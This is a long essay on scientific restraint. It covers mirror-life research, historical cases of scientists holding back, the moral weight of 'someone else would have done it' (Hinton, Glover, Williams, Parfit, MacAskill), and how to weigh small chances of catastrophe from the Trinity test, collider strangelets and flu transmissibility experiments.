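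The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria acknowledged that creating them had been a long-term goal for some of the group, and that most had been sceptical of the danger at first. Two of them, Adamala and Glass, describe in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* how they began working towards a mirror cell around 2018, looked forward to succeeding, and changed their minds when they learned what it might do. They call themselves passionate defenders of free research, but conclude that curiosity "is not a good enough reason" to make something so dangerous. In *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, McCarty and Moorhouse also name Michael Kay, a biochemist who works on mirror proteins, as someone who abandoned that goal.

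Curiosity had been a large part of the attraction. Adamala and colleagues list it first among the motives for the early work, and Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who helped lead the group, told Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that part of the appeal was simply the challenge. These scientists found a discovery sweet, came to think it might be catastrophic, and stopped without being forced to.

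Their decision to give up the work is less impressive than it sounds, for two reasons. First, they gave up fairly little. A mirror cell was decades away, chemists could already make useful mirror molecules without one, and both scientists could continue working on ordinary synthetic cells, which had been the centre of their careers. Second, research on ordinary synthetic cells is one of the two lines of progress that could eventually make mirror life feasible. In 2026 researchers at Adamala's university reported SpudCell, an assembly of non-living, non-mirror components that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations.

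The scientists were also slow to have qualms. The warning had been in print since 1992, and Adamala said she was embarrassed not to have raised the risk herself. Glass blames the separation between disciplines, since the chemists and the synthetic biologists did not know how far the others had got. Ornes suspects that the appeal of the science may also have hidden the danger. In that respect the mirror-cell researchers resemble Bethe and his colleagues at Los Alamos, who were too absorbed to think much about what the bomb meant. Curious scientists seem more likely to overlook a moral question than to disregard it once somebody has raised it clearly.

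### Who disagrees about mirror life?

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, leads the opposition to early restrictions. His laboratory makes mirror molecules, so he has both expertise and a stake in the outcome. Zhu (2025) argued in Nature that a mirror organism "lies well beyond the reach of present-day science". His group needed nearly four years to make a single large piece of mirror protein. It has been trying since 2016 to build a much simplified mirror ribosome, the machine cells use to make proteins, and is still years from success. Nobody can yet assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from ready-made natural parts. He wrote that restricting basic research now would be like banning alternating current long before anyone had electrified a city.

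Zhu called a prohibition on creating dangerous organisms uncontroversial, and has joined other researchers in drawing up voluntary limits. He proposed using the first ordinary self-replicating cell built from natural parts as a checkpoint, after which governments would still have time to legislate. He and Adamala mainly disagree about whether to build mirror ribosomes. She would stop short of them because she thinks the remaining steps would be fairly straightforward, while he wants to build them because they might speed up drug discovery.

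With his checkpoint, Zhu assumes that the gap between an ordinary synthetic cell and a mirror one will stay wide. He may be right, but Adamala and colleagues expect a method that works for ordinary synthetic cells to work for mirror cells once chemists can supply the parts. SpudCell falls short of the checkpoint but makes it look closer than it did in 2025.

Other critics doubt the danger itself. Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, told Ornes that mirror life was at about "position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, although he wants the discussion to continue. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, he also said he expects mirror bacteria to compete poorly with natural ones. Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a drug company, thinks the risk is worth considering but opposes restricting research too early,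 according to Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*.

The strongest scientific objection concerns glycans, the complex sugars on the surfaces of cells. Both left- and right-handed glycans occur in nature, even on pathogens, and immune systems can recognise both, so a mirror bacterium might be easier to detect than an isolated mirror protein. Researchers can test some of this without making anything dangerous, and Ireland reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, is offering grants for such experiments. The centre's own computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but the evidence that the immune system would fail to detect them is weaker.

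Much of the case for restraint is extrapolation, as critics say, but that doesn't make restraint premature. Mirror organisms offer few benefits that scientists can't get in other ways, so even a modest chance of irreversible harm is a strong reason not to make them. Giving up mirror ribosomes is harder to justify, because it could mean losing real medical benefits.

### What has been agreed by late 2026?

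There is wide agreement that nobody should make a mirror organism, but very little of it is binding. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and those of mirror molecules low. The board wants governments to define red lines, perhaps through a dedicated global forum, according to United Nations University's summary of the board's brief. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and several other American funders have said they will not fund research towards mirror organisms. Britain's research funding agency has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

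Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, knew of no group actively trying to make such an organism. But when scientists and officials met in Singapore at the end of September 2026, there was still no global ban, and scientists had not agreed at what stage research towards one should stop. The Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute, has convened an international working group to recommend where governments could introduce safeguards.

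Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* calls the result a moratorium that has held. This overstates it. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience complained early in 2026 that the major scientific bodies had not adopted a moratorium, even on research that would lead directly to mirror life. The restraint is instead a widely shared refusal, which some funders and one large government have backed with funding rules.

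Many of the meetings behind this agreement also share an organiser. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund is a nonprofit that several of the warning's authors helped to found and that Coefficient Giving partly pays for. It asked the National Academies in Washington to hold their workshop on the subject, and it provides the secretariat for Carnegie's group. These endorsements are therefore less independent of each other than a list of institutions suggests, although somebody had to organise the discussion and the shared organiser does not make the conclusions wrong.

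### How often do scientists hold back?

Famous cases of scientists holding back may not be typical. For *Forbidden Knowledge* (2005), Joanna Kempner, Clifford Perlis and Jon Merz interviewed 41 researchers at leading American universities, in fields that included neuroscience, genetics and sociology, about research they would not do or publish. Nearly half felt constrained by formal rules, which they mostly thought reasonable. Even more felt constrained by informal pressures, such as the likely reaction of activists, journalists or colleagues. Many learned of a limit only after they or someone they knew had crossed it.

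Ordinary scientists do give up questions that interest them, apparently quite often. But many of those whom Kempner and her colleagues interviewed were avoiding controversy, and the knowledge they avoided was seldom a threat to the world. Their answers suggest that scientists don't always follow their curiosity, but are poor evidence that conscience is what stops them.

In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, listed technologies that people had slowed or left alone even though they looked valuable. They include human cloning, geoengineering and *gene drives*, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. Her list counts against the inevitability claim at least as much as against the motive claim, since it suggests that societies can leave a tempting technology undeveloped for decades. But regulators, lawsuits and public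 distaste stopped several of the items, whatever the scientists wanted. The restraint also wasn't always wise. In one of Grace's examples, the American drug regulator blocked human trials of a vaccine against strep A bacteria for about three decades.

Any such count is biased because abandoned research leaves few traces. If a physicist thinks of a dangerous experiment and decides not to mention it, historians have no way to count it. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who has collected historical cases of restraint, argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that it is easy to forget technologies people chose not to develop, so technological progress looks more inevitable than it was. If the 2019 workshop in Virginia had included an immunologist who talked the others out of mirror bacteria, they would probably have dropped the subject without publishing a paper on it.

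Historical lists can also overstate restraint, because what looks like restraint is sometimes only a lack of money or ability, and sometimes concealment. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which Western governments did not fully uncover until around 1990. A survey done in the treaty's first fifteen years would have overstated its success. Nobody knows which of these biases is larger, so the lists can show that restraint happens but not how often.

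### When has restraint held?

Mint attributes the successful restraint on mirror life to five conditions: scientists agreed that nobody could contain the harm, no commercial capital had gone into the dangerous capability, the community was small, no state had staked its position on developing it first, and the pioneers were open to persuasion. Mint suggests the restraint might have failed if any one had been missing. One case cannot establish that, but comparing the four cases gives some idea of which conditions matter.

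| Case | Groups able to do it | Commercial reward when scientists called for restraint | Substitutes | Timing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Few, but growing fast | Small | Weakened bacteria and better containment | Before most of the experiments | Delay of about seven months, then regulated work |
| Transmissible H5N1 | Few | Small | Disputed | After the main results | Delay of a year, then a longer halt to US funding |
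| Heritable editing | Many | Small, now growing | Embryo screening, for most inherited diseases | Before any birth | Broad restraint, one known defector |
| Mirror life | None yet | Little for whole organisms | Chemically made mirror molecules | At least a decade ahead | Renunciation, so far untested |

The number of capable groups probably matters most, since restraint failed in He's case even though nearly everyone cooperated. Agreement about the danger mattered less than Mint suggests, at least for a short halt, because biologists argued fiercely about recombinant DNA and still observed the deferral. Substitutes help because scientists can give up one route to a result and still reach it by another. Holding back early helps because nobody has yet built a career or a company on the dangerous part. Four cases are too few to separate these influences with any confidence, especially since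 mirror life has nearly all of them.

Berg's colleagues and the flu researchers chose only to delay their work. The recombinant DNA delay was useful because it gave biologists time to design safeguards, and later evidence suggested that a permanent ban would have greatly set back medicine. But scientists who agree to wait seven months have not shown that they would give up a discovery for good. Only the mirror-life researchers have tried to do that, and even they would reconsider if the danger turned out to be small.

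The mirror-life researchers have kept to their commitment for two years, but nobody could have finished the project in that time. The technical report warned, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, that well-intentioned research would probably lead to mirror life by default if nobody raised serious concerns. Glass told the magazine he could imagine a future drug company promising completely safe mirror life and asking the public to trust it. Such a company would have money at stake, and its scientists might never have shared his alarm.

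## Does "someone else would have done it" excuse the person who did?

A scientist who gives up a dangerous discovery may wonder whether stopping will make any difference, since another laboratory can take up the work. A scientist who went ahead can take comfort in the same thought, as Hinton does.

Hinton's defence has a factual premise, that others would have done the same work at about the same time, and a moral premise, that people are not to blame for harm that would have happened without them. He could be largely right about the facts and still have no excuse, because the moral premise could be false.

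### How often do several people make the same discovery?

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Robert Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, called such cases "multiples", and in 1961 he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in the blog *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, a discovery has a single discoverer only because someone published before the rivals could finish. One of Merton's more plausible arguments, described by the historian John Hedley Brooke, is that scientists would hardly worry so much about priority if nobody were close behind.

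Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist, provides better evidence. He kept many of his discoveries to himself, and other people later made them independently. His case is about as close as history comes to showing what happens without a particular scientist's contribution. But rediscovery could take a long time. Cavendish worked out the relation between voltage and current in 1781, 46 years before Georg Ohm published what is now called Ohm's law.

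Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that discoveries are inevitable "only under certain, still poorly identified, conditions". Historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed, so nobody can say how many scientists must work on a problem before a solution becomes likely. Merton was criticising funders who wanted to save money by paying only one group to work on each problem, and he warned that if they cut the numbers far enough, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a time. The same would be true if enough scientists withdrew for reasons of conscience.

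Lists of discoveries made independently by more than one person cannot show how common such discoveries are, because nobody lists the discoveries made only once. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, reviews studies that tried to measure this. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said a rival had beaten them to a result at least once, but Clancy estimates from their answers that the risk for any one project was about 2.5%. In structural biology, where scientists submit protein models to a shared database before they publish, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer.

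Clancy then asks what would happen if a scientist dropped an idea. If the chance that someone else publishes it stays constant at 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody has done so after 20 years. Isolation during the Cold War had similar effects. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had struggled with one problem for 20 years when he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on problems like it.

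But important ideas attract more competitors. If an idea has a 10% chance of being published each year, the chance that it is still unpublished after 20 years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that science has plenty of redundancy in its main lines of research but little in its minor offshoots. The ideas most likely to be missed are those that turn out to be important but did not seem so beforehand, because few people are working on them.

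A larger study comes out more firmly on Merton's side. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, used a measure called the disruption index:

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

Here Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both, and Nₖ the number that cite only the references. A high score means later authors cite the paper instead of the work it built on. Among 12,564 influential papers with high scores, the researchers treated those that had displaced the same earlier work as versions of one discovery. They found that breakthroughs tend to come in multiples, with a few large clusters and many small ones. Merton's statistical model had predicted a much more even spread.

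The method is rough. Two papers can displace the same earlier work without making the same discovery, which would inflate the count. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, found that the index also misses some true multiples, because when one co-discoverer cites the other, that single citation can move a paper's score from the maximum of 1 to the minimum of −1. One of Li and colleagues' examples is also doubtful. They count Rosalind Franklin as an independent discoverer of DNA's double helix, but James Watson and Francis Crick had seen her data. The unevenness is still believable and agrees with Clancy's conclusion, so whether someone else would have made a discovery depends a great deal on which discovery it was.

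### Was Hinton replaceable?

Most neural networks learn by *backpropagation*. A program measures the error between the network's answer and the correct one. It then works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find how a small change in each connection would affect the error, and adjusts all the connections slightly to reduce it.

Several people developed backpropagation independently. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published the underlying way of calculating derivatives in 1970 but did not apply it to neural networks. Paul Werbos developed the method in his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard and later proposed it for neural networks. David Parker and Yann LeCun each arrived at a version in the 1980s. David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published the best-known account in Nature in 1986. Hinton has said that others invented the method first and that he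 gets too much credit for it.

Backpropagation would therefore have existed without Hinton. But it had existed for more than a decade before 1986, and hardly anyone had used it to train neural networks. Merton called the view that every discoverer but one is superfluous "logically air-tight and sociologically false". Scientists often overlook a published result, and each rediscovery gives it another chance of being noticed. The 1986 paper showed that networks trained with backpropagation could form useful internal representations of their own, and it made the method famous.

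Hinton spent much of his time afterwards continuing to work on an unpopular approach and training students in it. Before about 2010, neural networks fit Clancy's description of a vulnerable idea, one that proved important but had few people working on it. By 2012 the field was more crowded. A Swiss group had already won smaller image-recognition contests with similar networks on graphics chips, so something like AlexNet would probably have appeared within a year or two whatever Hinton's group did.

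Hinton's estimate of a week or two is right only if somebody else was that close behind him or could have made up the lost time later. Even at Clancy's higher rate of 10% a year, a second discoverer would take ten years on average to appear. This comparison is unfair to Hinton, because the rate applies to single papers and a field can usually reach the same capability by another route. Still, a delay of a year or two is easier to believe than a week, though nobody can measure it.

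Hinton sets Newton and Einstein apart from himself, but Merton would have seen only a difference of degree. He thought other scientists would eventually have made even a genius's discoveries, though it would have taken many of them to do what one genius did. So a scientist can bring a technology forward by years even if others would eventually have made the same discoveries.

### Will every possible technology be developed eventually?

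Bostrom's *technological completion conjecture* is a more general version of the inevitability claim. It holds that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) argues that neglecting a line of research only postpones the result, because other research may open an indirect route, or better instruments and understanding may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. For example, progress on ordinary synthetic cells brings mirror life closer, even though the scientists who once wanted to build it have stopped.

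The conjecture applies only if research continues, so a civilisation that collapsed or gave up research altogether would not be a counterexample. Bostrom names two ways it could be false even while research continues. A technology might be consistent with the laws of physics but too difficult for anyone ever to build, or people might be able to build it and never do so. A permanent renunciation of mirror organisms would be an example of the second, if the capability is important enough to count. However, nobody could confirm such a case, because someone might always build the technology later.

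Even if the conjecture is true, it does little to excuse Hinton, because it leaves open when and in what order people will obtain capabilities, and whether they will use them. The excuse works for a discovery he made in 1986 or 2012 only if someone else would have made it soon afterwards, and "eventually" could mean two centuries later. Order matters because a society is safer if it learns to control a technology before it learns to build it.

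### Glover's weapons scientist

Suppose, though, that someone else really would have done the work just as soon and as well. In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), the British philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did such research, but says, correctly, that an equally good scientist will take the job if he turns it down.

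Glover separated this excuse from a similar one, that a person's contribution is too small to matter. He answered that second excuse with a story about a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch. If each bandit takes one villager's bowl of beans, each has harmed someone. But each bowl holds a hundred beans, and nobody would notice the loss of one, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, yet each bandit can say he made no noticeable difference to anybody. Glover concluded that harms too small to notice still count. If it takes a hundred such acts to cause a noticeable harm, each person has caused a hundredth of it.

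The weapons scientist can accept all this. Each bean a bandit takes leaves the villagers with one fewer, so each bandit does a small part of the harm. But dividing up the harm does not help with the scientist, whose choice makes no difference because his replacement would have done exactly the same work.

Glover answered that the choice has effects besides the weapons. He wrote, in a sentence Stafforini reproduces on his website, that "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less". A refusal makes it easier for the next person to refuse, and an acceptance makes the work look more respectable. This is true, but a refusal has this effect only if other people hear about it. When Rotblat left Los Alamos he agreed to hide his reasons, so his departure could have encouraged very few people at the time. It had much more influence decades later, when he was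 a well-known campaigner and could explain it. A famous scientist's refusal should have more influence than an unknown one's, so Glover's answer is a bigger problem for Hinton in 2015 than for a graduate student.

### Williams's George

A different answer does not depend on side effects. In *Against Utilitarianism*, Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who has just finished his doctorate and cannot find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and their small children suffer from the strain. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he opposes chemical warfare. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job will otherwise go to a man with no such scruples, who will pursue the research with much more zeal.

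If only the outcome matters, George should obviously accept, because his family will be better off and the weapons will come more slowly. Williams objected that this reasoning treats George as equally responsible for what he does and for what he fails to stop others from doing, so George must arrange his life around what the rival would do. The rival's research would be the rival's own doing, even if George could have prevented it. George's opposition to chemical weapons is also one of the commitments that make him who he is. Williams argued that asking him to set it aside whenever doing so would lead to a better outcome is an attack on his integrity.

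Critics answer that George's refusal is self-indulgent because it keeps him morally pure while people he could have protected die from weapons his rival finished sooner. If he really hates chemical weapons, they argue, he would do more against them by slowing the work from inside than by staying away. Williams later replied that someone who refuses to do a terrible thing may simply be thinking about how terrible it is, not about his own purity.

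That is a fair description of many refusals, but it does not settle what George should do if enough lives depend on him. Williams seems to have accepted this. In his companion example, a traveller named Jim can save 19 of 20 captives by shooting one himself, and Williams thought it was probably right to shoot. George's case is less clear, partly because the older chemist claims things nobody could be sure of. For example, George might not keep working slowly once he had colleagues, deadlines and interesting problems.

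Neither side's argument helps Hinton much, because he did not find his research abhorrent and has not claimed that his rivals would have done it more dangerously. The careful-leader argument is based on the claim that "someone worse would do it", which is a stronger argument than "someone else would do it" because it gives the careful person a reason to take part.

### Parfit on what people do together

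The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit attacked the moral premise. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he described two people, X and Y, who shoot a man at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so X and Y can each truthfully say, "He would have died even if I hadn't fired." If harming someone means making him worse off than he would otherwise have been, then neither X nor Y harmed him, which is absurd.

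Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the act harms no one by itself. He defined the guilty group as the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. X and Y form such a group. A bystander does not belong to it, because X and Y could have prevented the harm without him.

Parfit's example does not quite fit the replaceable scientist. X and Y both fired, but the person who would have replaced Hinton did something else instead, and it seems unfair to put that person in a guilty group for what they might have done. If Hinton is alone in the group, Parfit's principle gives no grounds for blaming him, because he could not have prevented the result by himself.

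Suppose instead that only X fires, while Y stands behind him ready to shoot if he does not. The victim would have died either way, but X, not Y, killed him, and no court would acquit X on the grounds that Y would have fired. Philosophers call this *pre-emption*. A person can cause an outcome without changing whether it happens, so making no difference is not enough to clear someone of blame.

Scientific research also differs from shooting in that its harms usually come about through many other people's later choices, it often has large benefits, and the researcher may have had no way to foresee the result. These differences are better grounds for excusing a scientist than the claim that someone else would have done the same work.

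### A thousand researchers, one week each

Suppose 1,000 researchers each bring a dangerous technology forward by one week, and the effects add up. Each can say he hardly mattered, but together they have brought it forward by 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years.

Bringing a discovery forward by a week may also be worse than it sounds. If a technology were certain to kill everyone when it arrived, its arrival a week sooner would take a week of life from each of eight billion people, or about 150 million years in total. By the same reasoning, each researcher could claim credit for a week of the benefits if the technology were wholly beneficial, so someone who says his week does not count has to give up that credit as well as the blame.

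The example assumes that the effects add up, and they often don't. The table compares it with two other ways the same 1,000 people might produce the same 19 years.

| How the work fits together | Delay if one person leaves | Delay if all 1,000 leave | Sum of the individual delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone adds a week | 1 week | 1,000 weeks | 1,000 weeks |
| Any 900 are enough | None | 1,000 weeks | None |
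| Everyone is essential | 1,000 weeks | 1,000 weeks | 1,000,000 weeks |

"Someone else would have done it" describes the middle row, where each researcher's counterfactual effect is zero, although the group's is 19 years. So if Hinton's week is small because others would have filled his place, adding up such weeks would greatly underestimate the effect of the whole field. Where everyone is essential, adding up the individual effects would give more than 19,000 years, which is far too high.

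When people can replace each other, what would have happened without one of them is a poor guide to how much blame that person deserves. It seems more reasonable to hold each of them responsible as a participant, to a degree that depends on what they knew, how much they contributed and how free they were to stop. Each of 1,000 participants would then bear some blame, though usually a modest amount.

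The researcher who is deciding whether to leave has to guess what the others will do. In the middle row, his departure matters only if exactly 100 others also leave, because it then takes the number who stay below 900. Suppose he has no idea what the other 999 will do and thinks every number of departures is equally likely. He has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a delay of 1,000 weeks, so he should expect to cause a delay of one week, the same as in the simple example. If he is fairly sure that almost nobody else will leave, the delay he should expect to cause by resigning quietly is close to zero.

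A researcher can do more by changing what the others expect. The 39 flu researchers who paused their experiments in 2012 announced the pause jointly, so none of them had to worry that a fellow signatory would use the time to get ahead. Szilard failed in 1939 because he could not get the same assurance from the physicists in Paris. A researcher who says he would stop if the others did should, if he means it, support an agreement to stop when one is offered.

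### Replaceability as a guide to choosing work

In "Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference" (2014), William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, used replaceability to defend people who take lucrative, morally controversial jobs in order to give much of their pay to charity. He argued that if they turned the job down, someone else would take it and do roughly the same harm, but would probably give away much less. On this view, a person's choice to take a job should be judged by the difference between what they do in it and what their replacement would have done. That comparison also includes whatever the replacement now does elsewhere.

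Employers can seldom fully replace someone who turns down a job. They may hire someone less able, wait a year or leave the post empty. Each additional good applicant also makes it slightly cheaper for an industry to grow. These effects are small for ordinary jobs and large where talent is scarce. AI companies that pay enormous sums for a particular researcher evidently do not believe the next candidate would do as well.

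MacAskill can reply that his method allows for all this, since people using it estimate how replaceable they are, and someone who would be hard to replace in a harmful job should stay out of it. But this is hard to estimate, and the person doing it often has a salary at stake. MacAskill himself became more cautious, and in 2017 he and Benjamin Todd wrote for 80,000 Hours, the careers charity they had founded, that taking a seriously harmful job for the sake of a greater good is a mistake in the vast majority of cases.

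### Past work and future work

Hinton defends his past work by citing both replaceability and his limited awareness of the risks. According to CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024), he defines guilty regret as regret for doing something you knew at the time you shouldn't do. He says he has none, because he was not very aware of the risks. This is a good excuse for his work in the 1980s, and it would be just as good if nobody could have replaced him. It does not cover the misuse he foresaw in 2015, and replaceability does not excuse that either, for the same reason that it does not excuse a gunman with a substitute behind him.

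"Someone else will do it" is even weaker as a reason to do something in future. At most it removes an objection to going ahead. If others would do identical work, a researcher's taking part changes neither the dangers nor the benefits. To have a reason to take part, he must expect to do the work better or more safely than his replacement would, or to gain something else from it, such as money or the pleasure of discovery.

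The claim that someone else would do it is also less certain for future work than for past work. Hinton can point to the other people who found backpropagation, but a scientist who says that someone will soon build a superintelligence is making a forecast, and his own decision affects whether it comes true. If there is even a one in ten chance that nobody would replace him for ten years, his absence would delay the work by a year on average. He also knows much more about the danger than Hinton could have known in 1986, so he cannot later claim ignorance.

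## Can a discovery be worth a small chance of catastrophe?

If researchers can't justify dangerous work by saying that someone else would do it anyway, they have to show that the work is worth its dangers. In the summer of 1942, a few physicists in Berkeley faced an extreme case of this problem while working out how to build an atomic bomb. Edward Teller asked whether the explosion might set fire to the air.

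### Could the bomb have ignited the atmosphere?

Air is mostly nitrogen, and in a hot enough explosion nitrogen nuclei would collide hard enough to fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air faster than the heat escaped, the reaction would spread around the world. Oppenheimer was worried enough to go and tell Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory. Hans Bethe did the calculation and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in an interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

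In a 1946 paper, a year after the first test, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would add to the air with the energy that hot electrons would radiate away. Where they were unsure of the physics, they chose the more dangerous assumption, for instance that two nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they touched. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, though above 100 billion degrees the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. According to the abstract, reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could produce such temperatures.

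The three physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They also mentioned a "distant probability" that the air would burn in some more complicated way, and wanted further work. Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that they gave no odds of a disaster and no results from which anyone could calculate them.

The best-known odds come from the novelist Pearl Buck, whose 1959 magazine interview with Compton is retold in Nautilus's *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. According to Buck, Compton decided that the project should proceed only if the chance of disaster was less than three in a million. (Horgan says one in three million, probably by mistake.) Buck also quoted Compton as saying it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

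Bethe denied that any such probability had existed, but he gave two explanations for the figure. In the 1970s he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 2000 he told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, since he never corrected a story in which he risked everyone's life. However, Compton had only three years to object before he died in 1962. Soon after the war, Time reported, Bethe told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", but later he said there had been no chance at all. Compton may well have had such a limit in mind, but nobody seems to have calculated a risk to compare with it.

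### Three in a million, times everyone

Suppose the risk really had been three in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so the expected number of deaths was 0.000003 × 2,300,000,000, or 6,900. If scientists had run the test in a million identical worlds, everyone would have died in about three of them, an average of 6,900 deaths per world.

The Second World War killed roughly 30,000 people a day on average, so someone who counted only people then alive could have accepted Compton's limit if he expected the bomb to shorten the war by a day. The expected loss is far larger if future generations count. Kent supposes, very roughly, that ten billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, each living a hundred years. That makes 10¹⁷ future lives, and a three-in-a-million chance of losing them is an expected loss of 300 billion lives. Whether the test was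 worth the risk would then depend much more on how to value people who might never exist than on whether the risk was three in a million or one in a million.

The same arithmetic came up in 1999, when some people feared that a new particle collider at the Brookhaven laboratory in New York State might destroy the Earth. They worried that it might create *strangelets*, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this could not happen, but two groups also looked for evidence that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or making stars explode more often than observed, and the groups used this to calculate upper limits on the danger. One group put the risk below one in 50 million over the collider's planned ten years and called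 its limit safe.

Kent multiplied that limit by six billion people and got 120 expected deaths. The other group's most cautious limit, one in 100,000, gives 60,000. Kent argued that no government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 members of the public, and that a gamble with the same expected deaths is at least as bad. Alvaro de Rujula, who led one of the safety studies, called the multiplication "absurd".

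Kent had the stronger argument in this exchange, but his result is easy to misread. It is an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate, and he stressed that the true risk could be zero. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) contrasts a similar limit with the odds in a lottery. Some lottery tickets do win, but the collider figure is only an upper limit on the probability that the laws of nature allow a dangerous strangelet at all. Kent objected that the limits alone could not reassure anybody, so the case for safety had to rest on theory. One group accepted this and withdrew its reassuring remarks about the limits.

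Kent also asked how small a risk would be acceptable. British rules for radioactive waste required operators to keep reducing the risk until it was below one in a million a year, for accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people. Applying the same standard to an accident that would kill everyone alive gives a limit of about one in 10¹⁵ a year, or one in 10²² if future generations count. Kent admitted that these limits might be too strict, because they leave out the benefits. Basic physics might have a small chance of leading to something that saves an enormous number of lives, and nobody can be confident that this chance is smaller than one in 10¹⁵.

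### How dangerous is a flu laboratory?

Better data exist for estimating the risk of pathogen research, because laboratory infections have been recorded. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) estimates the danger of making flu viruses more transmissible, the kind of experiment that flu researchers had paused in 2012. American high-containment laboratories had reported four worker infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. The paper puts the chance that such an infection would spread widely at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does the work.

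Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a pandemic from an escaped virus would infect a quarter to two-fifths of the world and kill between 1% and 60% of those infected, or 20 million to 1.6 billion people. Their *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (2015) corrected the expected toll to between 2,000 and 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about how deadly the virus would be.

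Ron Fouchier, who ran one of the laboratories in question, used the same structure for the calculation but changed nearly every number. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he concluded that his laboratory, with ten workers, would start an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered him in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015).

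| Fouchier's reason | His adjustment | Lipsitch and Inglesby's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None of the recorded American infections was viral | Fewer than one infection per 70,000 worker-years | The record is too short to show this, and laboratories abroad had viral infections |
| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | Divide by 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccines and antiviral drugs for workers | Divide by about 14 | The infection record already reflects such protection, and the drugs may not work on a new virus |
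| Protected workers would shed less virus | Divide by 100 | A factor of 5 to 8 is more likely, if anyone notices the infection |
| Quarantine | Divide by 100 | No data support this, and it also depends on noticing the infection |
| The virus is adapted to ferrets | Divide by 2 | Then the experiments also tell us less about human pandemics |

Fouchier's divisions reduce the estimate almost three-million-fold. Several of the precautions must lower the risk, as his critics agreed. But multiplying their effects together is valid only if the precautions fail independently, and one mistake can defeat most of them at once. In three accidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public-health agency, staff sent dangerous material out of high containment because they wrongly believed it was harmless. The people who received it had no reason to use an airtight cabinet, take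 antiviral drugs or go into quarantine. Fouchier's answer therefore holds only if any accident happens inside his laboratory and someone notices it.

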